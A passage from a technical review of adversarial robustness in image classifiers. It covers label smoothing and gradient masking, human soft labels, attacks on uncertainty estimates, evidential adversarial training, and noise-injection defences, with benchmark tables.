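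Shafahi and colleagues had more success with logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on the size of all logits to the loss. One network trained this way was 52.3% accurate under the 20-step attack and 40.9% accurate under 1,000 steps. They call this drop slight, but concede that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks.

### Misleading gradients

Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing without noise on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network with α = 0.9. The table shows the accuracy of this network and of an adversarially trained network at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

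| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD on each wrong class in turn | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| PGD with automatic step size (from AutoAttack) | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from 20 starting points chosen to vary the output | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| PGD perturbations transferred from a normal network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

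The smoothed network has almost no robustness. Perturbations made for a different network fool it far more often than standard PGD with full access to its gradients does, which is a well-known sign of gradient masking. Taking more but smaller steps also weakens the attack, whereas the adversarially trained network scores about the same either way.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small gradients alone would not explain this, and the direction must be misleading. Fu and colleagues suggest that following the gradient to lower the true class's logit often leads to a point where that logit is still the highest, although another class's logit exceeds it elsewhere within the perturbation limit. Larger steps and varied starting points help the attack find these misclassified points. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why training on smoothed labels has this effect.

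They still recommend label smoothing when a low level of defence is needed quickly. Their transfer test is a strong argument against this, because an attacker who trains an ordinary network on the same task can fool the label-smoothed network on more than 90% of images without access to its weights.

### Alone and with adversarial training

Jin and colleagues tested both losses with and without adversarial training. They trained three ResNet-18 networks for each method and averaged the results. Adversarial training used half clean and half perturbed images, with a limit of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, were:

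| Attack and L∞ limit | Entropy alone | Smoothing alone | Adversarial training | Adversarial + entropy | Adversarial + smoothing | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 95.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 84.0 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 4/255 | 21.1 | 24.6 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 67.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 37.5 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 53.9 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 8/255 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 46.7 |
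| Margin attack, 40 steps, 8/255 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 43.6 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 16/255 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| Margin attack, 40 steps, 16/255 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 14.5 |

Without adversarial training, accuracy with either loss drops below the 10% expected from random guessing when the attack takes 40 steps at 8/255. Some robustness remains at 4/255, though a stronger attack would probably remove much of it. Both losses look useful against the ten-step attack, but each of its steps is a tenth of the limit, so a pixel value that starts near its original can reach the limit only if the gradient hardly ever changes sign.

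Jin and colleagues also took images on which the gradient attack had failed and tried 10,000 random perturbations of each. This search fooled the smoothed network on 15% of these images and the entropy-trained network on 6%. It did not fool the adversarially trained networks, with or without the entropy term, on any of them.

Adding either loss to adversarial training raises clean accuracy by one to two points, regardless of attack strength. The gain in robustness at 8/255 is less certain. For the entropy term, it is 5.0 points under PGD with 10 steps, 2.9 points with 40 steps and 0.9 points under the margin attack. For smoothing, it falls from 4.4 points to 0.1. Because these gains shrink as the attack improves, they may be partly due to masking, and Jin and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

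The gain at 16/255 is more convincing because the entropy term still adds about seven points under the margin attack and under an adaptive attack that uses smoothed labels in its own loss. At 8/255, the limit used in training, the entropy-trained network has 45.1% accuracy under the adaptive attack and TRADES has 45.2%, so the claim that the entropy term generally beats TRADES does not hold there. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the entropy term beats TRADES at 8/255 under the margin attack, with 22.2% accuracy against 20.7%.

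To explain these results, Jin and colleagues divided the logit gap by the norm of the network's Jacobian, which measures how fast the logits can change with the input. This ratio is similar to the one Shafahi and colleagues used, but for L2 perturbations. Jin and colleagues also measured how far the logits at an adversarial example deviate from a linear prediction, relative to the predicted change.

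| Training | Logit gap | Jacobian norm | Average ratio | Deviation from linear | Accuracy under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.55 | 72.26 | 0.19 | 4.4 | 0.3% |
| Entropy alone | 1.31 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 52.5 | 16.6% |
| Adversarial | 6.12 | 10.69 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 59.1% |
| Adversarial + entropy | 1.12 | 0.84 | 2.99 | 5.4 | 61.4% |

Entropy maximisation alone is less robust than the combined method, although judging by the ratio the two should be nearly equal. This is because its gradients are small only very close to the image, so they are a poor guide to the logits further away. Jin and colleagues attribute the combined method's success to gradients that stay small further out. Even with the combined method, the ratio rises almost fivefold while accuracy rises by only 2.3 points, so smaller gradients contribute little to robustness.

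Adversarial training does not rule out masking either. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates this with a purpose-built algorithm, Mask-AT, which combines single-step FGSM training with larger random starting perturbations and label smoothing. The resulting network appears much more robust than it is. The paper also cites an earlier finding that moderate smoothing improves adversarial training while excessive smoothing reduces robustness, and notes that leading methods of the time used higher levels.

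### Labels from people

Uniform smoothing softens the labels of blurred and clear images equally. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created the CIFAR10H dataset by collecting 511,400 human judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. They used the share of votes for each class as the label, so if 40 people see a cat and 10 see a dog, the targets are 0.8 and 0.2. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images, and the labels of the others stayed close to one-hot.

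Peterson and colleagues first trained eight network architectures directly on these images, with either one-hot or human labels. The human labels made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, which is useful for rejecting mistakes on clean images.

The evidence for adversarial robustness is much weaker. Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10, with the same eight architectures, on the newly labelled images, again using either one-hot or human labels. The attacks had an L∞ limit of 4 brightness steps, half the usual 8. Under single-step FGSM, average accuracy across architectures was 24.5% with human labels and 20.8% with one-hot labels. Five architectures improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Under PGD, accuracy was 1% with human labels and 0% with one-hot labels.

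Peterson and colleagues emphasise that training on human labels roughly halved the average loss under FGSM, from 5.7 to 2.8. Under PGD, the loss of networks trained this way rose more slowly and soon levelled off. They conclude that these networks take much more effort to attack. But PGD still changed nearly every prediction, and a uniform guess would have had a loss of only 2.3. The lower loss means that the networks were less confident in their wrong answers, which could help a rejection rule. However, Peterson and colleagues did not test such a rule or attack the networks to raise their confidence. They also compared human labels with other soft labels only on clean images, so it is unclear whether the information from people mattered under attack or whether any softening would have worked as well.

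### Softening and selecting individual examples

Collecting 50 judgements per image is expensive, but an attack on the network can also indicate how soft each label should be. Two methods from 2020 use this information in opposite ways. Like CCAT, customised adversarial training softens labels more for larger perturbations. It raises each image's perturbation limit as long as the network withstands the attack, so robust images get softer labels. Adaptive smoothing by adversarial vulnerability gives the softest labels to the images that are easiest to attack, mainly to improve calibration. Both methods limit the logit gap, so their robustness needs the same checks for masking as uniform smoothing.

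Uncertainty can also determine which examples to train on. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction in Pediatric Congenital Heart Disease*, trained a network to detect weak pumping of the heart's left ventricle from children's electrocardiograms.

1. Compute the entropy of the network's prediction for every training example and keep the 30% with the highest entropy.
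2. Encode each of these recordings with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and reconstructs it.
3. Use 20 steps of PGD to perturb the compressed version so that the reconstructed recording raises the loss. This keeps the result closer to a plausible heartbeat than changing the signal directly.
4. Train on the perturbed recordings with their correct labels.

The purpose was to cope with scarce data. Yang and colleagues trained on 10% of 124,265 recordings and tested on 54,230 unperturbed ones. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the network scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for patients with pacemakers, whose recordings are unusual and rare. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat.

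| Training on 10% of the data | Ejection fraction ≤ 50% | ≤ 40% | ≤ 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial, all examples | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial, most uncertain 30% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training itself. Selecting uncertain examples adds 0.02 to 0.04, and for the lowest ejection fraction the confidence intervals overlap, at 0.64–0.70 with selection and 0.61–0.67 without. Selection also reduces the number of attacks per iteration by 70%, which may be just as valuable.

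Yang and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack, so their study does not show that entropy-based selection makes a network more robust to adversarial examples. There is also reason to doubt that it does. They describe high-entropy examples as close to the decision boundary, but that distance depends on the gradients as well as the logits, and entropy depends only on the logits. Jin and colleagues' normally trained network had an average logit gap of 10.55, which means almost no entropy, yet an attack fooled it on nearly every image. Selecting by entropy would leave out many images that are just as easy to attack.

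## Reliability of uncertainty estimates under attack, and evidential adversarial training

A user who rejects uncertain inputs relies on the network being less certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Robust accuracy does not measure this. An attacker can also leave every predicted label unchanged and alter only the uncertainty, so that the user accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

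### Attacks that leave the label alone

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack that lowers a network's confidence on images it classifies correctly and raises its confidence on images it gets wrong.

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class with respect to the pixel values, and keep only the signs.
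2. If the prediction is right, move every value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every value the other way.
3. Check the label. If it is unchanged, keep the perturbed image. Otherwise halve ε and try again, up to 15 times, and fall back on the original image if nothing works.

In one example, the classifier is more confident that a pair of binoculars is a tank than that a real tank is one.

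Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack. The perturbations can also be smaller than usual because no image has to cross the decision boundary. The attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, but can estimate this well with a second accurate classifier. Some attackers don't need this information. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval.

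### AURC and AUGRC

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage with the risk-coverage curve. They sort the inputs by uncertainty and accept only the most certain ones. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages.

The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) uses a different risk, the number of accepted wrong answers divided by the total number of inputs, which equals selective risk times coverage. The table shows both measures for four images, one of which the network gets wrong. The four risks are for coverages of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

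| Position of the wrong answer | Selective risks | AURC | Generalised risks | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.06 | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Second most certain | 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.27 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Most certain | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

Accuracy is 75% in every row. Moving the error from second place to first adds 0.25 to AURC but only 0.06 to AUGRC, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate AURC.

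Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNetB0, which correctly classifies 77.67% of images on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the black-box version, they computed the gradients on ten other networks.

| Largest change to a pixel value | AURC, white-box | AURC, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 0.00005 | 0.081 | – |
| 0.0005 | 0.292 | 0.079 |
| 0.005 | 0.553 | 0.185 |
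| 0.05 | – | 0.301 |

At that accuracy, the highest possible AURC is about 0.558, which occurs when the network is more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. The white-box attack at 0.005 comes close to this maximum, and almost all of the network's 20% most confident answers are wrong. The smaller perturbations are below one brightness step, though, so an ordinary image file could not store them.

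Averaging several networks helps somewhat. In the black-box setting, with gradients taken from a network of the same architecture and a limit of 0.005, a single ResNet50 went from 0.070 to 0.437 and an ensemble of five from 0.064 to 0.279. Training a network to reject inputs offers little protection by itself. SelectiveNet has a separate output for selecting which inputs to accept, and one version misclassified 0.67% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted. An attack on that output raised this error rate to 7.7%, and an attack on the ordinary softmax confidence raised it to 8.3%.

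Galil and El-Yaniv also tried an adversarially trained network and concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection against their attack.

### Are robust networks harder to mislead about uncertainty?

By contrast, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that adversarial training already protects uncertainty estimates, so no special defence is needed.

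Their theoretical argument covers two classes, A and B. Suppose that images like x belong to A with probability z. Ordinary training has the lowest loss when the network gives A exactly this probability. Now suppose that an attacker can always lower the probability of the true class by β. If the network gives A a probability p on the clean image, the expected loss becomes

L(p) = −z log(p − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − p − β)

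and it is lowest at

p = z − β(2z − 1)

This moves p towards one half. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. An adversarially trained network should therefore be underconfident on clean images.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that, with two classes, an attacker who cannot flip a label cannot reach maximum entropy either, because entropy is highest exactly at the decision boundary. They also conclude that an attacker who wants to lower the entropy to a given value must reduce it by more, because it starts higher. This second conclusion is weaker, since the theorem limits where the entropy starts and not how far a perturbation can move it. The proof also treats β as a given, although β depends on the network, and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues present the theory as a guide for research and acknowledge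 that it covers only two classes.

The experiments attacked 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 150-step PGD on 8,000 test images per dataset. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. One attack lowers the entropy by raising the probability of the class the network already predicts. The other raises the entropy by pulling the output towards the uniform distribution. The difference between the two resulting entropies is the image's uncertainty span, and a small span means that the attacker can change the network's uncertainty only slightly.

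They also report a signed calibration error, which is positive when accuracy exceeds confidence. The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Mean span | Signed error, clean | After lowering entropy | After raising entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, strong augmentation | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10, IKL loss | 67.7% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
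| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| WideResNet-70-16, generated images | 66.1% | 0.56 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, original data only | 49.3% | 0.82 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| WideResNet-28-10, decision-boundary method | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The results largely support the prediction of underconfidence. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks are underconfident, some severely. Even after the attack that lowers entropy, only five are overconfident, and none by more than 0.06. On ImageNet, the four older networks become overconfident under this attack, by 0.12 to 0.28, while the four newer ones do not.

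The network that was the exception on clean CIFAR-10 images also has the smallest span, 0.15. It is the RobustBench network that did much worse against transferred perturbations than under AutoAttack. Ledda and colleagues mark its span as unreliable because its gradients are known to mislead attacks.

A small span is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. Dividing all of a two-class network's class scores by 100 would make every output close to uniform and every span close to zero, but it would not change the ranking of images by confidence or an attacker's ability to alter that ranking. Something similar seems to happen among the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, where a small span has a rank correlation of only about 0.44 with high robust accuracy, but about 0.84 with underconfidence on clean images. The networks with small spans are mostly those that are underconfident in general.

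This may explain why the two studies disagree, since Galil and El-Yaniv measured the order of the images, while Ledda and colleagues measured the size of the changes. Ledda and colleagues also report no results for an ordinarily trained network, so their study does not show how much adversarial training reduces the span.

Ledda and colleagues did test the order in one setting, by mixing CIFAR-10 images with images from ten classes absent from training, which should have higher entropy. An attacker then lowered the entropy of the new images. For five of six networks, the probability that a random new image had higher entropy than a random familiar one fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, in the last row of the table, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than chance.

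### Robust accuracy and ranking in one benchmark

Sournac and colleagues compared the ranking of errors across adversarial training methods under the same conditions. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds each. They tested ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, each with and without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training. They also tested IKL-AT, which replaces the penalty in TRADES with a modified version, the improved Kullback-Leibler (IKL) divergence; TRADES-EMFF, which adds evidence-based uncertainty from several sets of features; and their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT).

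The table shows results for the larger architecture, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. The attack is AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255. AUGRC is multiplied by 100. The AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
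|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.79 | 12.32 | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| Adversarial + AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 2.96 | 11.64 | 85.1% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 3.83 | 12.82 | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| TRADES + AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 3.58 | 11.26 | 81.0% | 93.9% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.48 | 11.27 | 81.4% | 93.2% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 3.67 | 14.03 | 80.1% | 93.2% |
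| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.20 | 10.70 | 85.7% | 97.0% |

IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training, but its AUROC on clean images is 5.4 points lower, meaning that its uncertainty estimates are worse at ranking wrong answers above correct ones. TRADES, with or without AWP, shows the same pattern. An IKL network also had one of the smallest spans in the study by Ledda and colleagues, which is further reason not to assume that a small span means a good ranking.

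AUGRC mixes accuracy and ranking. With accuracy a, it follows from the definition that for a large test set

AUGRC = (1 − a)²/2 + a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC)

The first term depends on accuracy alone. For ordinary adversarial training under attack, it accounts for 11.70 of the 12.32, so differences in the attacked AUGRC column mostly reflect the number of errors.

### How evidential adversarial training works

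An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class. An evidential classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all the possible sets of class probabilities. For each class k, the network produces a non-negative number e(k), called the evidence, and from it

- the Dirichlet parameter α(k) = e(k) + 1
- the total strength S = Σ α(k), summed over all classes
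- the predictive mean p(k) = α(k)/S, which serves as the class probability

Suppose there are three classes and the evidence is 7, 1 and 1. The parameters are then 8, 2 and 2, the strength is 12, and the mean is 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With evidence 39, 9 and 9, the strength is 60 but the mean is the same. The image is equally ambiguous under both predictions, but the probabilities are less uncertain in the second, where the standard deviation of the first class's probability is 0.06 instead of 0.13. The strength is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty without the need to run several networks.

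A training step of EV-AT has four parts.

1. Run the network on a clean image and compute the evidential loss. It rewards a high predictive mean for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others.
2. Start from a random perturbation within the limit. Use PGD to make the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, η(k) = log α(k), differ as much as possible from their values on the clean image. The IKL divergence measures the difference.
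3. Compute the same divergence at the end point of the attack. This is the alignment loss.
4. Update the weights to reduce the evidential loss plus β times the alignment loss, with β = 20. EV-AT also uses AWP.

Steps 2 to 4 have the same structure as TRADES, but they compare log-parameters instead of class probabilities. Applying the softmax function to η gives the predictive mean, so the values η(k) act as class scores. Raising every η(k) by the same amount increases the strength but leaves the softmax output unchanged. Sournac and colleagues want the alignment loss to keep the strength stable as well, but the IKL divergence does not penalise such a rise because it depends only on the softmax outputs and on differences between scores.

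Lemma 1 bounds the effect of small changes in η. If a perturbation changes every η(k) by at most ρ, it multiplies every α(k) by a factor between exp(−ρ) and exp(ρ). The sum S changes by a factor in the same range, so each class probability α(k)/S changes by a factor between exp(−2ρ) and exp(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, S changes by at most about 10%, and a class probability of 0.50 stays between 0.41 and 0.61. Sournac and colleagues add a known bound on how much the entropy can change when the probabilities change slightly. An input whose entropy is far enough from the rejection threshold therefore stays on the same side of it.

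The lemma does not bound ρ. The alignment loss is unaffected by equal shifts of every η(k), and it reduces other changes only at the points that PGD finds around training images. A different perturbation of a test image may therefore cause a larger change. The bound on the class probabilities holds for any softmax network whose scores change by at most ρ, not only those with Dirichlet outputs.

The ablation figures below are averages of clean and AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with AugMix, an augmentation that blends several altered copies of an image.

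| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| EV-AT | 71.5% | 6.67 |
| Cross-entropy as the loss on clean images | 69.6% | 7.88 |
| No AWP | 68.5% | 8.21 |
| Alignment of α instead of log α | 67.3% | 10.26 |
| Alignment of the predictive means | 64.6% | 10.43 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy attack in step 2 | 71.3% | 6.38 |

Working with logarithms is clearly important, but attacking the log-parameters is not, since the usual attack on the label gives a slightly better AUGRC. Without AWP, EV-AT does no better than ordinary adversarial training, which has 67.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 7.93 in this setting.

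### The measured gains

EV-AT has an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked images. TRADES with AWP, the best existing method in the benchmark, has 70.3% and 7.68, and TRADES alone has 68.5% and 8.49. EV-AT also takes a third less time per epoch than TRADES with AWP.

EV-AT's advantage over TRADES and IKL-AT comes largely from better ranking. Under attack with basic augmentation, it is slightly less accurate than IKL-AT, yet its AUGRC is lower (better). Its advantage over ordinary adversarial training comes from higher accuracy, since its average AUROC is lower with three of the four augmentations. EV-AT therefore recovers most of the ranking quality that other recent methods lose, but does not surpass ordinary adversarial training, the oldest method in the table.

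Results in other settings are less uniform. On the smaller architecture, ordinary adversarial training has a lower average AUGRC than EV-AT with two of the four augmentations on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with the larger architecture and basic augmentation, IKL-AT has higher accuracy than EV-AT (47.9% compared with 46.9%) and a lower AUGRC (17.5 compared with 18.0).

Sournac and colleagues define the rejection score as the entropy of the predictive mean, but their main results for EV-AT seem to use a different score. In a separate comparison that scores every method by this entropy, the existing methods have the same clean AUGRC as in the main results, while EV-AT's rises from 2.64 to 2.85 with one augmentation and from 2.78 to 3.00 with another. EV-AT still has the best average over clean and attacked images in this comparison, but its lead on attacked images is small. Under PGD with 100 steps,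 its AUGRC is 13.14 with one augmentation, compared with 13.41 for TRADES with AWP. With the other augmentation, the figures are 13.16 and 13.28.

### Whether the attacks targeted the entropy

Sournac and colleagues evaluate with AutoAttack and with PGD of 20 and 100 steps. All three attacks are designed to produce a wrong label, not to lower the entropy of a wrong answer or raise the entropy of a right one. The benchmark therefore measures how well uncertainty flags errors caused by an attacker who ignores the rejection rule. The stronger attack on CCAT showed that this kind of evaluation can miss serious weaknesses.

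AutoAttack is a particularly mild test of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong answers. Every method in the table has a higher AUROC under attack than on clean images, up to 97.5%. Sournac and colleagues conclude that this separation disappears under attack, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The AUROC probably rises because the usual implementation of AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to change the label. The right answers then come from clean images and the wrong ones from perturbed images, which are easy to tell apart.

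PGD perturbs every image, and the ranking looks much worse under it. With ordinary adversarial training and one of the augmentations, AUGRC rises from 12.20 under AutoAttack to 15.54 under PGD with 100 steps, and for IKL-AT with the same augmentation it rises from 12.14 to 14.06. Accuracy is about four points higher on average under PGD than under AutoAttack, so by the formula above the AUROC must have fallen from 90% to roughly 75%. An attacker who perturbed correctly classified images to look uncertain and misclassified ones to look certain, as Galil and El-Yaniv did, would presumably lower the AUROC further. How EV-AT would fare against such an attacker is an open question.

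### Objections to evidential models

The main theoretical objection is that ordinary labels do not teach a network how large the strength should be. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier work that found no strictly proper scoring rule (a loss that is lowest only when the network reports the truth) for such distributions over probabilities.

The losses in their paper illustrate the problem. The one in the main text reduces to −log p(y), the ordinary cross-entropy of the predictive mean, so multiplying every α by ten leaves it unchanged. Their list of settings gives a different loss, the average of −log π(y) over all class probabilities π drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. This loss falls as the strength grows. For example, if there are two classes and an image belongs to the first 90% of the time, the expected loss is 0.383 with α = (9, 1) and 0.330 with α = (90, 10).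 The loss is lower at the larger strength whether the network has seen ten such images or a million. The penalty on evidence counteracts this only for the wrong classes. The strength therefore depends on the penalty and the details of training as well as on how much data the network has seen.

Sournac and colleagues reply that evidential uncertainties often rank inputs well in practice, which is all that rejection requires. That is a fair answer if the score is the entropy of the predictive mean, which does not depend on the strength, but it is a weaker defence of using the strength to measure epistemic uncertainty. The evidential loss seems to help in some other way, since replacing it with cross-entropy worsened AUGRC from 6.67 to 7.88.

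Another objection is that evidential classifiers, like ordinary ones, can make confident errors on adversarial examples, as earlier work cited by Sournac and colleagues found. EV-AT is meant to prevent this by training on perturbed images. When Sournac and colleagues removed the alignment loss, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 1%, so the Dirichlet output itself provides no robustness. But clean accuracy fell to 39% in the same test, which suggests that training had gone wrong in other ways.

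## Networks with random weights, activations or outputs

Unlike the networks described so far, a stochastic network draws new random noise each time it runs, so its output for the same input can vary. Training with this noise may make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input, and the noise can also hinder attacks by adding random error to the gradients an attacker computes. In the defence that later researchers examined most closely, the gain came from the gradient error and vanished once the attack averaged out the noise.

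### Where the noise enters

A designer can add noise to a network's input, its internal activations or its weights. Suppose a single unit has inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 4, so its output is 11. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input gives the output a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. Adding the same noise to each weight instead gives 0.1 × √(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.22, and adding it directly to the output gives 0.1. Input noise therefore changes the output more when the weights are large, as does weight noise when the inputs are large.

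The network can predict from one draw of the noise or average the class probabilities over S draws:

p̄(x) = (1/S) Σ p(x, θ(s))

Here θ(s) stands for all the noise in draw s. Averaging takes S passes through the network but makes the prediction more stable.

More noise can make a network more robust, but it can also reduce clean accuracy. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested a network with noise on the input and the internal feature maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly reduced clean accuracy but added no robustness, while a standard deviation of 0.07 added some robustness but reduced clean accuracy. High robustness required noise in every layer.

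### Random self-ensemble

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution. The noise level is set by hand, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 elsewhere for the main CIFAR-10 network, so training cannot shrink it. The network is otherwise trained as usual, without adversarial examples. At test time, it averages its probabilities over several noise draws, and accuracy on clean images stops improving after about ten.

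Adding noise only at test time does not work. When Liu and colleagues did this to a network trained without noise, clean accuracy fell to about 20%.

Training minimises the average loss over the noise, but the final answer depends on the average probability. Since −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

−log 𝔼[p(y | x, θ)] ≤ 𝔼[−log p(y | x, θ)]

Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction, which explains why clean accuracy stays high.

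Liu and colleagues also show that small noise adds a term proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which measures curvature. They argue that the noise penalises the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. Their derivation does not establish this, because a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature, so the term would not penalise it.

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a misclassified image while keeping the L2 size of the perturbation small. A constant c sets the weight given to misclassification relative to perturbation size. Against this attack at c = 0.03, the random self-ensemble was 86.1% accurate, compared with 8.9% for an undefended network and 47.9% for the next best defence. At c = 0.2, its accuracy was 34.8%.

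These baselines were weak because the adversarially trained network in that comparison was trained only on single-step FGSM perturbations. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than their method but took about ten times as long. A later comparison lists the random self-ensemble at 40% under PGD on CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained network of a different architecture at 46.1%.

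### Parametric noise injection

That comparison comes from Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, who let training choose the amount of noise. They replace each weight v by

v + α · η

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the weights in that layer. The coefficient α starts at 0.25, and each layer learns its own value. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.04, the initial noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

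Noise mostly increases the loss on clean images, so learning α by gradient descent on those images removes the noise. In a ResNet-20 trained normally, α fell below 0.01 in every layer. Rakin and colleagues prevent this by combining the noise with adversarial training, giving clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss. They also leave out weight decay for α, because it would pull α towards zero.

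The attack used during training has to run on the noisy network. When Rakin and colleagues included noise in both the attack and the weight update, α settled between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers and at 0.033 or less in the others. When they generated the perturbations without noise, α was close to zero in every layer but one, where it grew to 5.9, and clean accuracy dropped to 71%.

They describe this as a balance in which more noise strengthens the defence but reduces clean accuracy. A less favourable explanation is that noise inside the attack makes its gradients less accurate, so the perturbed images it produces are easier to classify. Training may keep α large for this reason, even if the noise removes no adversarial examples.

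The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-20 are consistent with this. All networks had adversarial training, and the attack was seven-step PGD at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Location of the noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Under PGD, noise off at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 39.1% | – |
| Weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Input | 85.1% | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Layer outputs | 85.2% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
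| Layer inputs | 84.7% | 43.6% | 33.5% |

Weight noise improves robustness by 6.8 points while it is switched on, but switching it off leaves the network less robust than one trained without noise. This effect is weaker in larger networks, and a ResNet-56 trained with noise kept a small advantage after the noise was switched off, at 41.6% compared with 40.1%. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 perturbation of 1.97 to fool a wider ResNet-20 with or without noise, but for ResNet-18 the noise raised this figure from 2.39 to 2.63.

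Rakin and colleagues concluded that gradient masking did not explain their results. They checked for five common symptoms of it, such as black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and found none. They also increased the number of PGD steps to 100, and the noisy network still did better than one trained with ordinary adversarial training.

### Noise with a learned covariance

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) adds noise in one place only, to the activations just before the last layer, and lets its strength depend on direction:

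h(x) = W(f(x) + z) + b, with z drawn from N(0, Σ)

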